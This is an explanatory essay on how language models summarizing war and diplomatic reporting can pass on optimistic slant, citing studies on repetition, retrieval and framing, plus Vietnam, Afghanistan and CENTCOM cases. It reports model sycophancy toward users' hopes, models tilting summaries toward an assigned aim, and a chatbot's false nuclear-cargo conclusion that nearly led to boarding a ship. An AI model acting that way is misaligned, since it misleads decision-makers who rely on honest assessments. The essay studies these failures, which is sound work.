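# Language models summarizing crisis reporting and the risk of inheriting source optimism

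## What a crisis summary does and where a slant can enter

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and one of their most common uses is summarizing documents. In a war or diplomatic crisis, officials receive far more reporting than they can read, and some now use these models to summarize part of it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists media summarization among the tasks that government and industry have proposed for AI in military decision-making. The familiar danger is fabrication, where a summary includes a claim found in none of the documents. A summary with no factual errors can also mislead, by making the outcome people hope for look likelier than the evidence warrants.

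Suppose an official in a foreign ministry asks a model to condense 200 overnight reports on ceasefire talks into one paragraph, and to say how likely a ceasefire is within a month. The official wants a situation assessment, meaning a judgement of what is happening and what is likely next, with a stated degree of certainty. Of the reports, 150 repeat the mediator's remark about "some progress on procedural questions". Another 30 describe shelling. Twelve quote a member of one delegation, whose side refuses to discuss withdrawal. The other 8 concern aid convoys.

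This file is slanted before any model summarizes it, even though nobody in the example has lied. The slant is called source optimism, the tendency of the available reports to make a hoped-for outcome look more likely than the evidence warrants.

### From the wires to the file

A slant can enter when reports are collected, because a summary can draw only on what is in the file. A mediator's press conferences get reported. But a delegation that has decided to walk out may not say so until morning, and a town under fire may have no working phone network, so the overnight reports contain little about either. Probasco and colleagues describe a similar military problem, in which a single sensor produces so much of the data that both people and computers give it too much weight.

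A report is an independent source if it rests on its own access to the facts rather than on another report. By that standard, the 150 reports of the mediator's remark count as one source, and the repetition adds almost no evidence for a ceasefire. Large-scale copying is common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-identical text at another outlet. The true share is higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection and their software missed every article that a language model had reworded. Of the 150 matched pairs they labelled, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 27 were false matches.

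Retrieval selects which documents enter the context, the text a model receives before it answers. Many current models can take in all two hundred reports at once, but an official who puts the question to a ministry's whole archive depends on a search. A search returns documents that resemble the query, so "progress in ceasefire talks" and "obstacles to a ceasefire" bring back different reports.

People word their questions less neutrally than they think. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found across 21 studies with 9,906 participants that prior beliefs influence people's search terms, which then influence what they believe afterwards. The first link is weak, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24 on six assigned topics. The second is stronger. When the researchers randomly assigned people to read ChatGPT's answers to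 questions slanted one way or the other, beliefs moved with the slant, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. In a study where participants picked their own topic, only 8% reported searching to confirm what they already thought.

A hopeful official can tilt the search results without meaning to. This differs from sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user believes, wants or hopes, because even a model with no sycophancy would still be summarizing a one-sided set of documents. The wording of a question can also affect the answer after the documents have been retrieved. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports that on health questions, a query that presupposed the wrong answer made a correct response less likely in every setup tested, including one where the model read a single document.

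Factual documents can shift a model's answer if they all favor one side. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added factual but one-sided texts to a collection covering 210 controversial questions, until these made up about a fifth of the documents on a topic. The answers of all four models they tested shifted toward the added side. Automatic faithfulness checks do little to catch this shift, because they compare an answer with the retrieved documents, and an answer that accurately restates a one-sided set scores well. Yang and colleagues also point out that instructing a model to be balanced cannot supply the reports that retrieval did not return.

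### How a model writes the summary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the instruction, the documents and the text it has written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings, which developers first tune by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers and then rewards for the kinds of answer that human raters or automated graders score highly. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

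No separate component in this process checks how many independent sources support a claim. A model may work this out while summarizing, but the process does not guarantee that it will.

Inherited slant is a tilt in a summary that comes from the documents the model is given, here the overnight file, or from the years of earlier crisis reporting in its training text. Post-training can also introduce sycophancy, because raters may score an agreeable answer above an accurate one.

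Metales and colleagues tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They gave four models false claims about invented people, so the models had little to go on besides the supplied reports. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims when given one report and 71% when given three identical reprints from different outlets. For phi4, the figure rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four but since superseded, went from 64% to 76%, a rise that was not statistically significant. It accepted none of the claims when a note stated that the reprints came from one wire story. The note was less effective when the three reports were worded differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro then accepted every claim without a note, and 36% with a note identifying the reports as rewrites of a single story. The ministry's file looks more like the reworded condition, because 150 reporters and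 editors will have put the mediator's remark into their own words.

The source of a claim also matters. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) had 13 open-weight models choose between two conflicting facts attributed to different sources. The models favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. Repeating the less favoured source's claim was enough to reverse the preference, even when the same source repeated it. Telling the models to disregard repetition helped but usually did not restore the original ranking. These were forced choices about fictional entities, which is very different from writing a paragraph about a war. Still, in the ministry's file both effects would favour the mediator, an official source who appears throughout, over the delegate who refuses to discuss withdrawal and appears only twelve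 times.

The evidence on whether document order affects summaries is mixed. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three articles on abortion in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but their factual consistency scores did not change significantly. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tried four orderings of political news on 13 models and found no significant effect. Large models are good at finding a fact wherever it appears. When Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the one relevant document around among twenty, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by only 2.2 points on average between its best and worst positions. But finding a fact on request is easier than giving it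 due weight unasked, so this result doesn't establish whether order affects summaries. Order looks like a minor contributor to slant, and shuffling the documents is an easy way to check.

### True sentences, wrong impression

Suppose the model returns this summary: "The mediator reported progress overnight, and the delegations will meet again on Thursday. Differences remain, and shelling continued in some areas." The source reports support every statement, so a checker who traced each one back to a report would pass the summary.

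In the reports, the mediator spoke of *some* progress, on *procedural* questions. The summary drops these hedges and limits (a hedge is a word or clause that marks uncertainty or attributes a claim to someone). It also reduces the refusal to discuss withdrawal, probably the most important item of the night, to "differences remain". The summary puts the good news first and leaves the bad news vague. Researchers call this framing, which means selecting and wording facts so that one reading of them is more prominent. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, describe it as working through "selective emphasis and omission". *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that many summarization systems rely on how often a view occurs to select content, which pushes out rarer views, and that models condensing conflicting evidence may drift toward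 a consensus that does not exist.

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured how far wording and order can tilt a summary when the facts stay the same. They wrote 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against, and had 12 model configurations summarize them twice, once neutrally and once in the role of an institution with an aim, such as raising enrolment or selling a financial product. The models kept nearly all the facts, including 99.6% of the unfavourable ones under the neutral instruction and 98.5% in the institutional role. But in that role, 11 of the 12 configurations moved favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones, and all 12 tilted the wording toward the institution's aim. The study counted changes such as writing "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900.

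None of these scenarios concerned a war, and the tilt was measured against each model's own neutral summary, so *JANUS* gives no reason to think that a model given no aim leans hopeful. The finding is relevant to a ministry whose standing instructions to the model include an aim such as supporting the peace process. *JANUS* also shows that counting the facts in a summary is a poor test of slant.

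### Putting a number on it

The official also asked for a likelihood, which is easier to check as a number than as a word such as "likely". Such words leave room for a slant, which is one reason intelligence services publish official scales for them.

A sensible estimate starts from the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. If 20 of 100 comparable rounds of talks had led to a ceasefire within a month (the figures are made up), the base rate would be 20%, and any move away from it would need support from the overnight reports. A news file seldom includes the base rate. Probasco and colleagues recommend wording that does. A system can report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, rather than state that there is a 90% chance of an uprising. This prompts the reader to ask how many cases there were and how similar they were.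 Probasco and colleagues note that there are at most hundreds of recorded uprisings.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives outcomes a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Judging calibration therefore takes many estimates, not just one night's. Calibration does not remove uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues observe that knowing a fair coin lands heads half the time does not help anyone predict the next toss.

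The usual yardstick for a set of probability forecasts comes from meteorology, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what is now the Brier score. For yes-or-no events it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the forecast probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If the model gives a ceasefire an 80% chance and none happens, that forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64; a forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09.

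Squaring an error removes its direction. A forecaster who gives 80% to a ceasefire that fails and one who gives 20% to a ceasefire that holds both score 0.64, though only the first was too hopeful. Detecting optimism requires a measure that keeps the sign, such as signed bias, which is the average forecast for hoped-for outcomes minus how often they occurred. A positive value means optimism.

### The reader

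The paragraph now reaches a reader who is short of time and wants the talks to succeed. Probasco and colleagues warn of automation bias, the habit of trusting an automated system even over one's own judgement, and expect it to be worst where a system has combined large amounts of data. They add that skew in the data may do more harm when it matches what the operator already believes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists recency bias as a risk, which matters when the file contains only last night's news.

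A reader can add optimism that a text does not contain, as an old story in Probasco and colleagues' paper shows. According to Herodotus, King Croesus asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians and was told that he would destroy a great empire. Croesus optimistically assumed this meant the Persian empire and attacked. The oracle's answer was accurate, but the empire he destroyed was his own.

### What counts as optimism, and whose

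Political bias is different from optimism. Huang and colleagues measured it by sorting news articles into left, centre and right according to their publisher, then checking whether a summary represented the three groups equally or in proportion to the input. A summary of the ministry's file could pass both checks and still be too hopeful, because newspapers of every leaning may carry the mediator's remark. Applying proportionality to the reports themselves would even be harmful, because three quarters of them repeat one person.

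An upbeat summary can be accurate, and if the delegations really are close to agreement, a gloomy one would be slanted. A ceasefire's collapse does not prove that a forecaster who gave it an 80% chance of holding was too optimistic, since a calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions fail about one time in five. Showing excess optimism requires comparing the claim with the evidence available at the time, or comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

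The remedy for a tilt depends on its origin, which a tester can look for by changing one thing at a time. If replacing the hopeful file with a balanced one removes the tilt, the summary inherited it from the documents. If the file stays the same and the answer shifts when the official mentions hoping for a deal, the cause is sycophancy. If the tilt persists with a balanced file and a reader who has revealed no preference, it comes from the model. The model may have inherited part of that tilt from hopeful text in its training data, but an outside tester will rarely be able to tell.

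Whether a summary is optimistic depends on whose hopes are meant. The official in the example wants a ceasefire, but a general whose troops are advancing may want the talks to fail, and would see a summary that plays down the mediator's progress as optimistic. A tester therefore has to specify the outcome and who hopes for it before scoring any summaries.

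## Why war reporting runs optimistic and how a model could pass it on

A mediator in ceasefire talks has reasons to sound hopeful however the talks are going. Announcing that they are failing may make failure more likely, and both delegations may stop trusting the mediator. So mediators tend to report "some progress" on good days and bad. Oman's upbeat accounts of its mediation in February 2026, shortly before the Iran war, are a recent example. Such statements are weak evidence of progress, even when they aren't lies, because the mediator would probably have said much the same if the talks were going badly.

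Reporters repeat these statements because they often have little else. They can seldom get into the negotiating room or to the front, and a spokesperson offers a quotable line before the deadline. The political scientist W. Lance Bennett argued in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990) that mainstream American journalists "index" the range of views they report to the range in official debate. If Bennett is right, the press corrects official optimism mainly when officials disagree in public, so optimism they all share would reach the news largely unchanged.

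War reporting also runs optimistic because the people who report on a war are often running it, so a bad report reflects on their own work. Young's *Foreign Assistance Lessons from Afghanistan* describes how this happened in the American effort. Young was a deputy director at the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that Congress set up in 2008, and drew on more than 1,200 interviews by its staff. Congress pressed senior officials for progress, the officials pressed their staffs, and so on down the chain of command to the trainers working alongside Afghan units. The trainers were usually new to the job and could not make the units improve any faster, but they could change how the military measured improvement.

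### Numbers that had to show progress

Early in 2011, after nine years of rebuilding, none of the Afghan army's 134 battalions could operate independently. In March a congressman asked the American commander, General David Petraeus, how quickly to expect improvement over the next six months. In August the US military changed its highest rating from "independent" to "independent with advisers". By February 2012 it had given 12 battalions the top rating. The Defense Department also told Congress that the number of police units with the top rating had risen from 0 to 39. According to Young, the department used seven rating systems between 2010 and 2014, and then began classifying the results.

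The figure of 39 was accurate under the new definition, so a summary that repeated "from 0 to 39" would pass a check against its source but mislead anyone who did not know that the category had changed.

Aid agencies also overstated progress. In *U.S. Lessons Learned in Afghanistan*, his testimony to Congress as head of SIGAR, Sopko (2020) described a "pervasive tendency to overstate positive results". USAID, the American aid agency, had reported that Afghan life expectancy rose by 22 years between 2002 and 2010. Its starting figure came from a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate based on limited data, and a later WHO report put the rise at 6 years for men and 8 for women. USAID's starting figure for maternal deaths came from a survey of four of the country's roughly 360 districts.

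SIGAR found in a 2021 review that evaluators also tended to soften their language, since a bad evaluation could lead to a programme losing its funding. One adviser recalled that USAID had asked for the word "mafia" to be removed from a description of high-level corruption. The Afghan government's collapse that August exposed a fragility "concealed by years of confident assertions of progress", in the words of SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025).

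Contrary evidence was publicly available. Gene Aloise, SIGAR's acting head, told reporters that the agency's quarterly reports showed a growing number of districts falling to the Taliban, and that "you could predict the future" from them, according to Defense One (2025). Aloise understates how much hindsight helps with that prediction. But a file that included the quarterly reports would have given a very different picture from one made up of press conferences.

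The record for Vietnam is more complete because a libel trial in 1984 and 1985 brought out what the historian Edwin Moïse calls "a huge amount of information" about American intelligence there. The dispute was over the size of the enemy's forces, known as the order of battle. In May 1967 the US military command in Saigon put the total at 292,000, while the CIA thought it was probably around 500,000. Most of the gap concerned irregulars, such as guerrillas and village militia. Ford recounts in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* that one CIA analyst traced the command's figure for irregulars to a guess the analyst's own team had made in early 1962. The command also relied heavily on South Vietnamese government sources and generally did not use intercepted enemy radio signals.

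The command's motives are on record. General Creighton Abrams, its deputy commander, wrote in August 1967 that "we have been projecting an image of success", and warned that journalists would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher count. The colonel in charge of the count privately told a CIA analyst that he agreed with the 500,000 estimate but had to stay within 300,000.

In September the CIA's negotiator gave way. The two sides settled on 249,000 troops, listed 85,000 political cadres separately, and gave no number for the village self-defence forces. The formal estimate of 13 November went lower still, with at most 208,000 regulars and guerrillas in its conclusions, compared with a total of 285,000 to 305,000 in the previous year's estimate. Part of the drop came from the change in categories. The estimate acknowledged that the enemy's full strength was considerably greater, but only deep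 in the text, while the low figures were at the front. Eight days later General William Westmoreland, the American commander, told the National Press Club in Washington that enemy strength was steadily declining. At the end of January 1968 the enemy attacked across the country in the Tet Offensive.

Ford was a retired CIA officer and tells this story largely from the agency's side. The lower count had defenders, some of them within the CIA. George Carver, who had negotiated the compromise, argued the enemy's failure to follow up the offensive showed the figures were roughly right. The agency's head of analysis thought the evidence for the higher number was "spongy". The true number is still open to argument, but there is much less doubt that the ceiling was political, because officers from the command's own intelligence staff later admitted it.

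Four years earlier, the same pressure had changed the wording of an intelligence estimate. In February 1963 the intelligence agencies wrote in a draft estimate that "very great weaknesses remain" in South Vietnam, among them poor morale and a lack of firm leadership. John McCone, the director of the CIA, sent it back and told the drafters to seek the views of senior policymakers. In the April version they wrote that "Communist progress has been blunted and that the situation is improving". The situation got much worse that spring. The slant came from the readers' hopes, so it is the human counterpart of sycophancy in a model. Anyone who later summarized the April version would have inherited the slant from the source.

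### Central Command and the missing pattern

In 2015 two intelligence staff at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, alleged that their superiors were altering reports to make the campaign against Islamic State look more successful than it was. For the DoD Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017), investigators interviewed 120 witnesses. They also measured whether the edits made reports more or less optimistic, which studies of slanted reporting rarely do.

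The investigators drew a random sample of 140 intelligence products and found both a first draft and a final version for 137 of them. They counted 223 edits, excluding grammar and similar corrections, and 60 of these changed the tone. Thirty edits made Islamic State look weaker and 15 made it look stronger. Seven made the Iraqi forces fighting it look stronger and 8 made them look weaker. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 90% level the investigators had chosen. They also rated the tone of each document as a whole. Editing made Islamic State look stronger in 9 documents and weaker in 5, a significant difference in the opposite direction from the one alleged.

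The inspector general did not substantiate the charge of falsification and found no systematic or intentional distortion, but did find some basis for the analysts' suspicions. Editors had changed "flee" to "leave" and "slow progress" to "deliberate progress" in describing Iraqi forces. The command's director of intelligence relied so heavily on the views of officers in the field that products sometimes left out reports those officers had not confirmed, when a caveat would have been enough. Almost half of the analysts at the command's intelligence centre who gave an opinion believed that someone was skewing the intelligence in some way.

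Some analysts also held back assessments that they thought would clash with their leaders' story. Comparing the sample's drafts with the final versions gives good evidence about editing but cannot detect this self-censorship, because an analyst who expects an edit may write the hopeful version from the start.

A Joint Task Force of the House of Representatives had been harsher in its interim findings in 2016. It concluded that the command's products were inconsistent with the judgements of many of its senior analysts. HSToday, a news site on homeland security, quoted the task force's finding that the intelligence was "typically more optimistic than actual events warranted". The task force said the same of many of the command's press releases and public statements.

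The two investigations conflict less than they seem to. The task force compared the command's output with events and with other agencies' work, whereas the DoD Inspector General mainly looked for intent and for a pattern in the edits. Some intelligence officials from outside the command told the inspector general that the command's products were generally more optimistic than their own, though still within reasonable bounds. Reports can be optimistic without anyone intending it, and a model that summarizes them receives the same text whether or not the optimism was deliberate.

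### Reports that lean toward alarm

The Vietnam, Afghanistan and Central Command cases are well documented because something went wrong and somebody investigated. Gloomy reports about a war that then goes well seldom lead to an inquiry. So the cases show that source optimism happens and how, but not how common it is.

Other pressures push reporting toward pessimism. News outlets compete for attention, and bad news attracts it. Robertson and colleagues, in *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (2023), analysed headline experiments from the website Upworthy and found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. Agencies that warn of attacks have reason to overstate threats, since a missed attack harms them far more than a false alarm. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons,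 but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Watchdogs are paid to find fault, and Sopko acknowledged complaints from the agencies SIGAR examined that it was too critical and ignored their successes.

Offices within one organization can differ in how optimistic they are. Ford's *Unpopular Pessimism* found doubt about Vietnam mainly among the CIA officers who wrote its finished assessments, while some of its operations officers enthusiastically shared the White House view and others were scathing about it. Where people worked did not reliably predict who would be right on a given day. In December 1967, the CIA's Saigon station warned that the war was probably nearing a turning point and that the coming enemy offensive would decide its direction. A week later, Carver, at headquarters, told the White House not to read this as the agency's considered view.

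A tester therefore has to measure the direction of slant for each kind of source and each kind of outcome. Signed bias measures this for sources that give probabilities. For other sources, a researcher can code statements as hopeful or gloomy and count the outcomes that followed. Pooling the results would be a mistake because coverage of a single war might be too alarming about the next attack and too hopeful about the talks. The two errors would cancel in an average, even though the coverage would mislead an official about both.

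### One statement counted eight times

Even a modest lean in the sources can become a large error if a reader counts the same evidence repeatedly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how large. It is simplest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

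The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the outcome is coming, divided by its probability if the outcome is not. Suppose mediators report progress in 90% of the talks that lead to a ceasefire and in 60% of those that fail. These figures are invented, but they fit mediators' incentives. A report of progress then has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so it is weak evidence. If mediators always reported progress, the ratio would be 1 and the report would carry no information.

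Suppose the chance of a ceasefire was 30% before the mediator spoke, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. The mediator's statement multiplies the odds by 1.5, which gives 0.64, or a chance of 39%. If eight articles repeat the statement, someone who mistakes them for eight independent sources multiplies the odds by 1.5 eight times, a factor of about 25.6, and gets a chance of 92%.

Then an independent report arrives from a delegate who says that the talks are stuck, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5.

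| Evidence counted | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 30% |
| Mediator's statement, once | 1.5 | 39% |
| Eight articles, as if independent | 25.6 | 92% |
| Mediator's statement once, and the contrary report | 0.75 | 24% |
| Eight articles as if independent, and the contrary report | 12.8 | 85% |

The delegate's contrary report should leave the official more doubtful than before the mediator spoke. In the naive count it has little effect, because the seven surplus copies have multiplied the odds by 17. Canceling them would take about four independent reports as discouraging as the delegate's.

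Even a partial version of this mistake matters. Real follow-up articles sometimes add a little information, for instance when a reporter calls a second delegate to check. But if the seven repeats add nothing and a reader still gives each one a quarter of the weight of an independent source, the reader's estimate before the contrary report is 57%, when it should be 39%.

Double counting makes an estimate overconfident, and that overconfidence is optimistic only if the copied statements are hopeful. If the eight articles had repeated one discouraging statement of equal strength, the correct estimate would have been 22% and the naive one under 2%.

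Removing duplicates cannot correct for missing reports. If the delegate's account never reaches the file, a reader who handles the copies perfectly will still estimate 39%, although all the evidence together supports 24%.

### From hopeful sources to a hopeful official

The claim that language models pass on the optimism of war reporting rests on four premises: the sources tend to be optimistic, the model's context over-represents optimistic sources, the model does not account for the sources' dependence on one another, and the reader does not correct the result. Some of these premises are more secure than others, and the conclusion does not always need all four. For example, if every available source is optimistic, the second premise is unnecessary, because even a representative context will be optimistic.

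There is good evidence that sources were too optimistic in particular wars, but for most other wars we don't know. The best evidence would be a complete set of statements from many negotiations, including the successful ones, with a record of what happened next. If talks succeeded as often as the hopeful statements implied, there would be no source optimism for models to inherit. The same data would also provide real frequencies to replace the invented 90% and 60% above.

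A ministry can check whether a file over-represents one side by tracing each report to its origin, counting the independent sources on each side, and comparing the file with a fuller record of the same days. In the Afghan case, the main question would be whether the file included SIGAR's quarterly reports alongside the official statements. Training text is much harder to inspect, and it may not have the optimistic slant that the argument requires. It probably includes years of official claims of progress, but also the histories and audits that discredited them. A model trained on both might discount the next such claim. The argument is therefore stronger for slant from the file than for slant from training.

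The premise about dependence can be tested, and the tests already described lend it some support, since models accepted a claim more readily after reading reprints of it. But those tests used invented claims, and a model summarizing a real war has background knowledge to draw on. A closer test would give a model the same crisis file twice, once with all eight articles and once with only one, and ask for a probability each time. If the other seven articles add no facts, the two probabilities should match. An answer of 39% both times would refute the premise for that file, and a jump toward 92% with all eight articles would confirm it.

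Readers' reactions are the hardest to predict. An experienced diplomat knows that mediators tend to sound hopeful and may discount the good news. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, came to distrust the military's accounts of progress in Vietnam, and in April 1967 took the unusual step of asking the CIA, a civilian agency, for regular independent assessments of enemy strength. But McNamara knew whose figures he was reading. A summary that turns eight articles quoting one mediator into "reports indicate progress" leaves out the source, which a sceptical reader would use to judge the claim. A reader who discounts every hopeful summary will also be too pessimistic whenever the model has already corrected for its sources' optimism.

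To test this premise, researchers could give officials the same summary with and without a line stating how many independent sources support each claim, then ask them how likely a ceasefire is. If the line made no difference, the officials were either already correcting for repetition or ignoring the line. Researchers could tell which by comparing the officials' estimates with the figure the evidence supports.

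## What is known of government use, and one near miss

Governments rarely publish how their intelligence staff use language models, so most of the public record consists of speeches, product descriptions, leaks and letters from legislators. It shows that agencies are giving models work much like the task in the ministry example. It also includes a case in which a false report written with AI nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

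### What the CIA has disclosed

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts use. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, these tools will sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to review. They will also help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, its rules for sound analysis.

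Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

Key judgments are the conclusions at the front of an intelligence assessment, and a busy reader may read nothing else. Drafting them is hard to separate from analysis, because the drafter first chooses which finding leads and how firmly to word it. The 1967 estimate of enemy strength in Vietnam, which put its caveat deep in the text, shows how much that choice matters. An analyst can reorder a model's draft, but must first notice that it needs reordering.

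Even editing for clarity carries some risk, because hedges are easy to cut when tightening a paragraph. Sorting reports is riskier, because an analyst cannot account for a report they never see.

Accounts of the CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report differ on human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written "without human involvement", while Defense One reports only that the agency used AI to generate it, which could mean that an analyst then checked the draft line by line. Neither account identifies the report's subject, the model that wrote it or the people who read it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resembled a crisis summary.

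Ellis also wants the CIA to buy from several AI companies, so that no single one can constrain what the agency does. That makes slant harder to track, because the results of testing one company's model may not hold for another's, and the agency would have to repeat the test whenever it switched.

### Soldiers, search tools and a president

Companies were selling tools for monitoring crises well before Ellis spoke. Fortune (2024) reported that Primer AI, an American firm, listed two unnamed intelligence agencies and military services among its customers. Primer offered searches in 100 languages to "detect emerging signals of breaking events" on Twitter, Telegram, Reddit, Discord and other sources. This is close to the ministry's task, but the material is probably worse, since people on social media repost one another constantly. Primer's sales description gives little idea of how an agency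 uses the product or how much anyone relies on the results.

The American military has since greatly expanded its use of language models. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to put leading AI models "directly in the hands" of three million civilian and military staff, at every level of classification. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* relays CNN's reporting that officials want AI in nearly every part of their work, including the analysis of raw intelligence. Several officials told CNN that tools and safety standards vary across the government.

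Leaders can also skip the analysts and ask a chatbot themselves. In October 2026, two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Donald Trump, citing press reports that he had "spent hours" in the Oval Office in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. His questions reportedly included how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

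That question asks for a situation assessment, and no analyst reviewed the model's answer before it reached the person deciding. A leader considering an operation may also reveal which answer they would welcome, either in the wording of the question or over hours of conversation. These conditions make sycophancy more likely, but whether it occurred depends on what Trump typed or said and what Grok replied. A transcript would be much better evidence of that than a press account of the meeting.

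### The Chinese ship

The clearest public example of a language model causing trouble in a crisis comes from spring 2026, during the Iran war. CNN reported it on 18 September 2026 in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which drew on four anonymous sources.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst asked an AI chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

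The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that the analyst had used a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

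CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the cargo posed any threat, according to Menon's *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (2026). It was also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government, though a former senior official said the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

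One anonymous person, therefore, called the report "entirely false", and CNN could not identify the cargo it described. The source may have had good grounds for saying so, but a reader cannot tell whether the ship held something harmless, something with both civilian and military uses, or something suspicious but unrelated to nuclear weapons.

The coverage of the incident has the same weakness as the ministry's file. Newspapers and websites in several countries ran the story, and members of both houses of Congress cited it in letters, but all of these accounts come from CNN and its four sources. None of them counts as an independent source under the definition used for the mediator's remark.

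Some of the retellings also changed the facts. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with discovering that the report was AI-generated, although in the other accounts the analyst from that command is the one who used the chatbot. Wilkinson refers to a misidentified ship, when the error concerned the cargo. Ynet attributes both the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources, while Menon attributes each to two. These small errors could all have been made without a language model, but they show how quickly a summary can lose details about who knew what.

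### A finished format and a weak source

The chatbot's first answer was a guess about a manifest. An analyst who reads such a guess on a chat screen knows where it came from and can ask for the evidence. Once the guess was in the standard format, officers elsewhere in the military had nothing to remind them of its origin. They were used to trusting documents in that format, partly because it normally means that an analyst has weighed the sources. Here the format took almost no effort to produce and was no longer evidence that anyone had done so.

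An official format could hide the weak sourcing of a hopeful summary in the same way.

The error in the ship incident was alarmist rather than optimistic, since it made a dangerous situation look real when it apparently was not. It is also hard to assign to one of the three origins of slant. If the intelligence from Hawaii already hinted at nuclear components, the chatbot may have inherited the error. If the analyst asked whether the cargo *could* be nuclear, its answer may have followed the suggestion. Or it may have produced the connection without any such prompt or source. Finding out which happened would require the analyst's queries, the documents and the chatbot's answers. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes three Democratic senators who wrote to Hegseth and the director of national intelligence in September about "potential AI-hallucination".

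Alarmist errors may surface sooner than hopeful ones. A report of nuclear components on a ship prompts an operation, and because that operation might start a war, officials have a strong reason to check the intelligence first. A report that talks are going well usually prompts people to wait, so they have less reason to recheck it right away.

In late February 2026 an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed around 120 children. AI's role in the error is disputed. Critics quickly blamed AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. Investigators later found that the military had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that its systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized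 in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data.

These explanations are compatible, since people may have failed to update a database that software then used. The missed note is the most relevant detail for a study of summaries, because the correct information existed but did not reach the people who needed it. A model that faithfully condensed the remaining documents would also have left out the school.

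### Advice from inside the intelligence world

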